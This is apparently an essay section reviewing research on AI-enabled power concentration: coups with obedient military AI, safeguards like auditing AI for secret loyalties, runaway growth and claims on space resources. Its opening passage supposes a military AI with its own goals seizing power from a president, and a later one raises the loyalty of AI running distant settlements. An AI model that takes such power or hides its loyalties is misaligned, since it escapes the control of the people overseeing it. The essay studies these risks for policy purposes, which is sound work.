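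Davidson also thinks a human coup could make an AI takeover easier. A president who wrongly believed that military AI was loyal might give it control of an army, use it to seize power, and later lose that power to the AI.

Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, hopes this prospect would deter plotters, since the head of an AI company already has a comfortable life and might not risk it if there were even a one-in-twenty chance that the AI had goals of its own. This resembles the argument from abundance, in which people with more to lose should be more careful. In the earlier example, a plotter who needed a 92% chance of success would have to be about 97% sure of the rest of the plan to accept that extra 5% risk, while one who needed only 56% could accept it easily.

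Davidson is not persuaded. He expects companies to deploy their AI widely whether or not anyone plans a coup, so a plot might add little to the risk they have already accepted. He concedes that a plotter would probably want to deploy AI faster than rival companies, and that leaders who took misalignment seriously would have a reason to hold back. The deterrent Filan describes therefore offers some protection, but only against leaders who understand the danger and believe it applies to their own AI.

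### Safeguards, and who could remove them

Forethought recommends that developers train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. It says governments should buy military AI from several independent suppliers and ensure that no one person commands enough of it to overthrow the state. It more tentatively suggests banning the use of fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. Independent auditors would check AI systems for secret loyalties, and companies' security measures would have to constrain even their most senior executives.

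The paper also recommends that more people know what the best AI can do and have access to it. Several trusted groups, such as auditors and legislators from all major parties, would have access to dangerous abilities so that no single actor had them alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. Forethought opposes merging frontier AI development into one national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. A single project could improve security and ease the pressure to race, but nobody outside it would be able to check its work.

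Training AI to follow the law is hard because laws are often unclear in the constitutional crises where obedience would matter most. Filan also worries that AI could be too obedient, and points out that the United States began by breaking away from Britain illegally. Davidson accepts that even a careful version of the rule might make some desirable changes impossible. He adds that once a country has automated its army, the army's AI will have some default about whom to support in a constitutional crisis, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

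A leader seeking power may remove the safeguards. Forethought researchers acknowledge a "real risk" of this, but believe that safeguards would still help considerably. A government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of information and decisions. Leaders would also find it harder to justify removing safeguards that barely reduce productivity. Opportunists might never attempt a coup if safeguards denied them an easy chance. Powerful people also have a reason to accept protections now, while they don't know whether they would gain or lose from a future power grab.

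The argument about opportunists is the most convincing of these, if the authors are right about how common opportunists are. The argument about suppliers is weaker when the person seizing power is a head of state. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that if there were a few AI companies, they might be in a weak position to refuse a government that demanded AI without guardrails. Competition between companies makes it harder for any one of them to stage a coup, but it could also help a president find a supplier willing to drop the safeguards.

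## Gaining dominance by growing first or claiming space resources

An actor could also come to dominate everyone else without overthrowing any government, either by growing faster than its rivals or by claiming valuable resources before they do. Safeguards against coups would do little to prevent this. It could happen even if everyone else became much richer, because power depends on each actor's share of total wealth.

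Getting rich is not in itself a power grab, but using that wealth to impose terms on everyone else would be.

### Early claims on Earth

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes several first-mover advantages, which are lasting gains from reaching a technology or resource before others. A country or company with the best AI could buy up rare earth minerals, or sign exclusive deals for the best power-generation sites, before others realise how valuable these will become. It could build huge solar farms on the high seas, where the law is unclear and rivals would struggle to challenge an established installation. It could file patents on an unprecedented scale, or use its temporary influence to shape regulation in its favour.

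Many people would gain from these deals at first. A landowner who sells a stretch of desert for twice its market price is better off, and customers may get cheaper electricity. The harm comes later, when no good sites are left for competitors.

Some of these advantages look fragile. Governments can tax or seize mines within their borders, and high prices encourage people to find new deposits or substitutes. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that resource prices have stayed surprisingly stable because extraction methods improved as demand grew. Patents usually expire after twenty years, but if a century of progress fits into a decade, a patent could remain in force through all of it.

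### How a small lead grows

If two economies both grow at 3% a year, one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. Under superexponential growth, the percentage rate itself rises over time, so whoever is further along the curve is also growing faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an economy whose size at time *t* is exp(*t*²). A leader on the same curve, but one unit of time ahead, has size exp((*t* + 1)²). The ratio between them is

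exp((*t* + 1)²) / exp(*t*²) = exp(2*t* + 1)

| Time | Follower's size | Leader's size | Ratio | Follower's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 55 | 20 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 55 | 8,103 | 148 | 0.7% |

Between times 1 and 2, the follower becomes 20 times richer, but its share of the total falls by about 86%. With ordinary exponential growth, exp(*t*), the leader would stay 2.7 times as rich as the follower.

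In this example, the follower always reaches each size exactly one unit of time after the leader. If it can copy the leader's technology and shorten that delay, the ratio grows more slowly or even shrinks. The ratio also keeps rising only if growth keeps accelerating. If both economies eventually reach the same ceiling, the follower catches up completely.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

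Tom Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an August 2025 post he calls speculative and tentative, whether the country that leads in AI could gain the ability to dominate the world without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He gives two arguments, one about superexponential growth and the other about unclaimed resources, especially in space.

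The growth argument depends on an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots keep building more of themselves. Davidson models an economy's size as *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is its starting size and *k* is a constant. In this model, an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output, the other countries together have 40%, and the two sides don't trade or copy each other. By the time the others have almost tripled their output, the leader's has grown nearly 200-fold and makes up 99% of the total. The growth formula soon gives the leader infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period before growth slows.

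Davidson says output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority of it. He thinks output may be able to double within weeks near the limits of technology, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

#### Trade

A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, because countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if every country got AGI at once, the other three-quarters could form a trading bloc and outgrow it.

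Davidson thinks the United States could reach that level through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States already produces about a quarter of world output, so the comparison makes sense only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's. That ratio is about one to three, and multiplying it by eight gives a share of about 73%. One historical case is weak evidence for a forecast, but the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

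Cutting off trade would do economic damage because no country can make advanced chips alone. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would keep its majority, and when economies double every year or faster, it might consider the loss small compared with gaining dominance. It could also separate gradually, or threaten to leave in order to negotiate trade that preserved its lead.

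This reply assumes that the break hurts everyone equally. A leader with 60% of world output would fall back to 50% if its output shrank by two-thirds while everyone else's shrank by half.

#### Copying

Davidson finds the objection from technological diffusion, the spread of technology from one country to another, much more convincing. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, which helped Japan and later China grow faster than the United States. The Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 built on training techniques from American companies. Davidson adds that OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. Buyers can also take apart chips and robots to see how they work.

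Companies in the leading country would have strong reasons to spread their technology, because most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. In Davidson's example, American AI directs German workers to build robots in German factories. Those robots then build the next generation there.

To prevent this, a government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized control of the United States might block them, since it could use obedient AI to control the economy and might want to dominate other countries too. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could lead a similar bloc.

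How well copying works also depends on how good the followers' AI is. If it is nearly as good as the leader's, they should be able to copy much faster than people do today. If they have to rely on human engineers, they might spend months working out how a robot was made and find that it is already obsolete. Raschka's December 2026 estimate of a three-month lag for open-weight models suggests that followers would have considerable help from AI, unless the leader kept much better models to itself.

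#### Setting a precedent

If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth can exclude the other 49 and outgrow them, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the 51. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, that AI might help the bloc's members make binding commitments, and that a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

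The reply about governments is the most convincing. Allies that share the United States' ideals could still worry that the country would no longer need them once it produced more than half of the bloc's output.

#### Military intervention

Davidson deliberately leaves military action out of his analysis, although it might decide the outcome. Nuclear weapons weaken the link between wealth and control. The American economy is already many times the size of Russia's or North Korea's, but the United States cannot dictate to either country, since both could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

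A country with 99% of world output might eventually be able to build defences that removed this threat, but its rivals might attack before it finished them, as they might with any missile shield. A country that vastly outgrew its rivals might therefore gain the means to dominate them but have no peaceful way to do it.

Davidson concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

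#### A single company

A company could coordinate its own trade more easily than a country could, but it would start with far less physical capital, such as factories and machines. Davidson imagines a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, competing with a world that has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If its capital doubled once a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, it would have only about $1.7 trillion by then.

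Davidson originally considered this outcome plausible but unlikely. He later judged it more plausible because the AI involved would be much better after a rapid improvement in software. The company would still have to keep its monopoly and persuade its government not to intervene, even though its growing industrial strength would obviously threaten national security.

### Claiming the Solar System

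Once technology stopped improving, countries that had fallen behind could catch up. Davidson argues that a leader could prevent this by claiming the Solar System while it was still ahead. Even if other countries later matched its technology, the leader would remain more powerful because it owned nearly all the energy.

Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the figure as "two-billionths", which is about four times too high.) MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that collecting 0.1% of the Sun's output in space, and turning a tenth of that into useful work, would increase world energy consumption more than a billion-fold. Asteroids, moons and other planets also contain far more of many materials that are scarce on Earth. Whoever established an industry in space first would have a further advantage over latecomers,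 who would still have to lift their equipment out of Earth's gravity.

The two authors compare this with Russia, which grew from a modest regional power in the mid-1500s into an empire by 1900, partly because it had better military technology. They argue that modern Russia is still powerful largely because of the territory it inherited. The example supports the claim that early acquisitions can survive revolutions and other changes of regime. It is weaker evidence that such acquisitions lead to dominance, since Russia has more land than any other country but has never dominated the world economy.

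Russia also took land from people who already lived there, whereas a country that claimed an empty asteroid might not make anyone poorer. Other countries could become richer every year and still end up with almost no influence.

Claiming space resources would make a leading country more dominant only if it could take a larger share of them than its existing share of world output. If a country with 60% of world output claimed 60% of the Solar System's resources, its share would stay the same, although the claim might make that share permanent. Davidson considers it plausible that such a country could claim more than 90%, but does not try to settle the question. Other countries would have strong reasons to resist, unless the leading country could convince them that it would respect their sovereignty.

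A permanent claim also has to withstand attack, and military writers disagree about whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage even close to Earth. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that advances in weapons, mobility and surveillance favour attackers. Townsend, in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, considers this a common misperception that pushes countries into an arms race. Both write about present-day military competition, so their arguments may not apply to huge solar collectors and mines spread across the Solar System.

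### Claiming other stars

MacAskill and Moorhouse think missions to other stars could follow soon after the first industry in space. The spacecraft would need to carry only information and enough machinery to start building from local materials, not people. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no obvious reason why such a "seed" for a civilisation would have to weigh much more than ten grams. An acorn weighing about a gram can grow into an oak, and two grams of storage as compact as DNA could hold maps of the connections in a million human brains.

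Forethought researchers estimate that about 10 billion galaxies are within reach, each with around 100 billion stars. The minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun puts out in a minute. The probes could reach the ten nearest star systems in around a decade and most of the reachable galaxies in 30 billion years. A rival who launched later could not overtake them, because nothing travels faster than light.

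This energy estimate leaves out the energy needed to slow down. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that invasion ships can use equipment at home to speed up but have to carry their own fuel for braking. That fuel adds weight, so accelerating the ship takes more energy. Settlers would have the same problem. At 99% of the speed of light, even an ideal rocket that turned all its fuel into light would have to set out with about 14 times the mass it was meant to deliver. The minimum energy would still be only a few minutes of the Sun's output, but nobody knows how to build such a rocket.

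#### Could the first settlers keep what they claimed?

If defending a star system is much easier than attacking it, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely, but say in a footnote that they are "not aware of a canonical discussion of this question" and that popular portrayals suggest the opposite. They argue that attacks across such huge distances would take a lot of resources, and that distant settlements would have less to fight over. Defenders could also surround their system with dust, which would almost certainly destroy an attacker arriving at near light speed.

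An attacker who wants to capture a system intact has to brake, which makes conquest harder. The case for defence is weaker against an attacker who only wants to destroy a settlement, because that attacker doesn't have to slow down. A projectile launched from four light-years away at 99% of the speed of light would arrive about two weeks after the light from its launch, leaving the defenders little time to respond. A cloud of dust might stop it, but they would have to keep the cloud in place and get their own ships through it.

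Whoever sent the probes would also have to keep control of settlements so far away that a reply to a message would take years. That would require AI at least as reliably loyal as the AI needed to sustain a lasting dictatorship on Earth. Without such AI, the initial division of space resources might last, but the settlements could become independent of the people who had claimed them.

A strong advantage for defenders would protect any division of space resources, fair or unfair, so the authors want countries to agree on a fair one before settlement begins.

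### An advantage for the least scrupulous

A race for unclaimed resources could reward whoever was most willing to take them. If nine of ten spacefaring countries waited for an agreement and the tenth did not, the tenth might end up with most of the resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a selection effect that favours the least morally conscientious actors. They expect similar pressures wherever caution slows growth, for example when one country protects the environment or the welfare of digital beings and another does not. More careful countries might lower their standards to keep up.

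This weakens the argument from abundance. Even if great wealth satisfied almost every leader, the few it did not satisfy could still end up controlling the future. People who value every additional galaxy equally would be among the most eager to claim galaxies.

The effect is not inevitable, because reckless actors can ruin themselves through accidents, and the other nine countries could stop the tenth if they acted together in time. They would first need to agree on what counted as an unacceptable claim.

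### Proposed agreements

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries could ban the ownership or use of space resources, or require United Nations approval first. These rules could be temporary, or take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Missions beyond the Solar System could require strong international consensus, which would give people time to decide how to share the stars, perhaps with help from superintelligent AI. They argue that other countries would be more likely to intervene early if exclusive claims clearly violated international law. Countries would have more reason to agree to such rules before they knew who would win, as with other deals about power after AGI.

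*How to make the future better* recommends preventing any single country from becoming dominant, since even a democracy could become autocratic once it no longer needed human workers or soldiers. It suggests developing AGI through a multilateral project, or having democracies other than the United States build up their role in the chip supply chain. It warns that these measures could worsen an international arms race.

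An agreement to divide resources peacefully could prevent a violent race but still be unfair, because it could make existing inequality permanent. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* criticises a proposed future in which people's pre-AGI shares of wealth persist in the long term. Its author considers that future much better than most of the likely alternatives, but does not think people should accept that distribution of wealth by default.

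### What space law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits countries from appropriating the Moon or any other part of outer space through claims of sovereignty, occupation or other means. On its face, this rules out the sort of territorial expansion Russia carried out.

The treaty is much less clear about extracted resources. A 2015 US law lets American companies own what they mine in space. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States and seven other countries first signed in 2020, state that extraction is not inherently national appropriation. On this view, a company could not own an asteroid but could keep everything it mined there. A country that put solar collectors in orbit around the Sun might not need to claim any territory.

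The United States and China are already competing over the Moon's south pole, which probably has substantial deposits of water ice. The Belfer Center's *New space race* notes that arriving first can give a country influence over later access and resource use. In mid-2025 NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy, ordered the agency to speed up plans for a nuclear reactor on the Moon and warned that the first country to build one could declare a keep-out zone. Such a zone could give a country much of the benefit of owning the land without formally claiming it.

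In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements on space by around 2027. They based this mostly on correspondence with senior international civil servants, but also cited a United Nations paper on UNISPACE IV, a proposed conference on the peaceful uses of outer space. The *UNISPACE IV negotiating document*, a draft from the UN's space office (UNOOSA), suggests holding the conference in July 2027 but leaves the dates in brackets for countries to settle.

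By July 2026 countries had still not agreed to hold the conference. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that many members of the UN's space committee supported holding it in 2027, but the committee makes all its decisions by consensus among what are now 110 member states. Austria, the proposed host, offered a large contribution, but this would still leave a funding shortfall. At their June session the members could not agree on a report, so the committee had no approved agenda for 2027. Italy, the committee's chair, was leading further talks aimed at settling the agenda at the General Assembly in October.

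Major agreements by 2027 therefore look much less likely than MacAskill and Moorhouse expected, and even a conference might not produce a binding treaty. They may have been right that rules for missions beyond the Solar System would meet little resistance, because few governments care about such missions yet. But countries would first have to negotiate an agreement that could include those rules.
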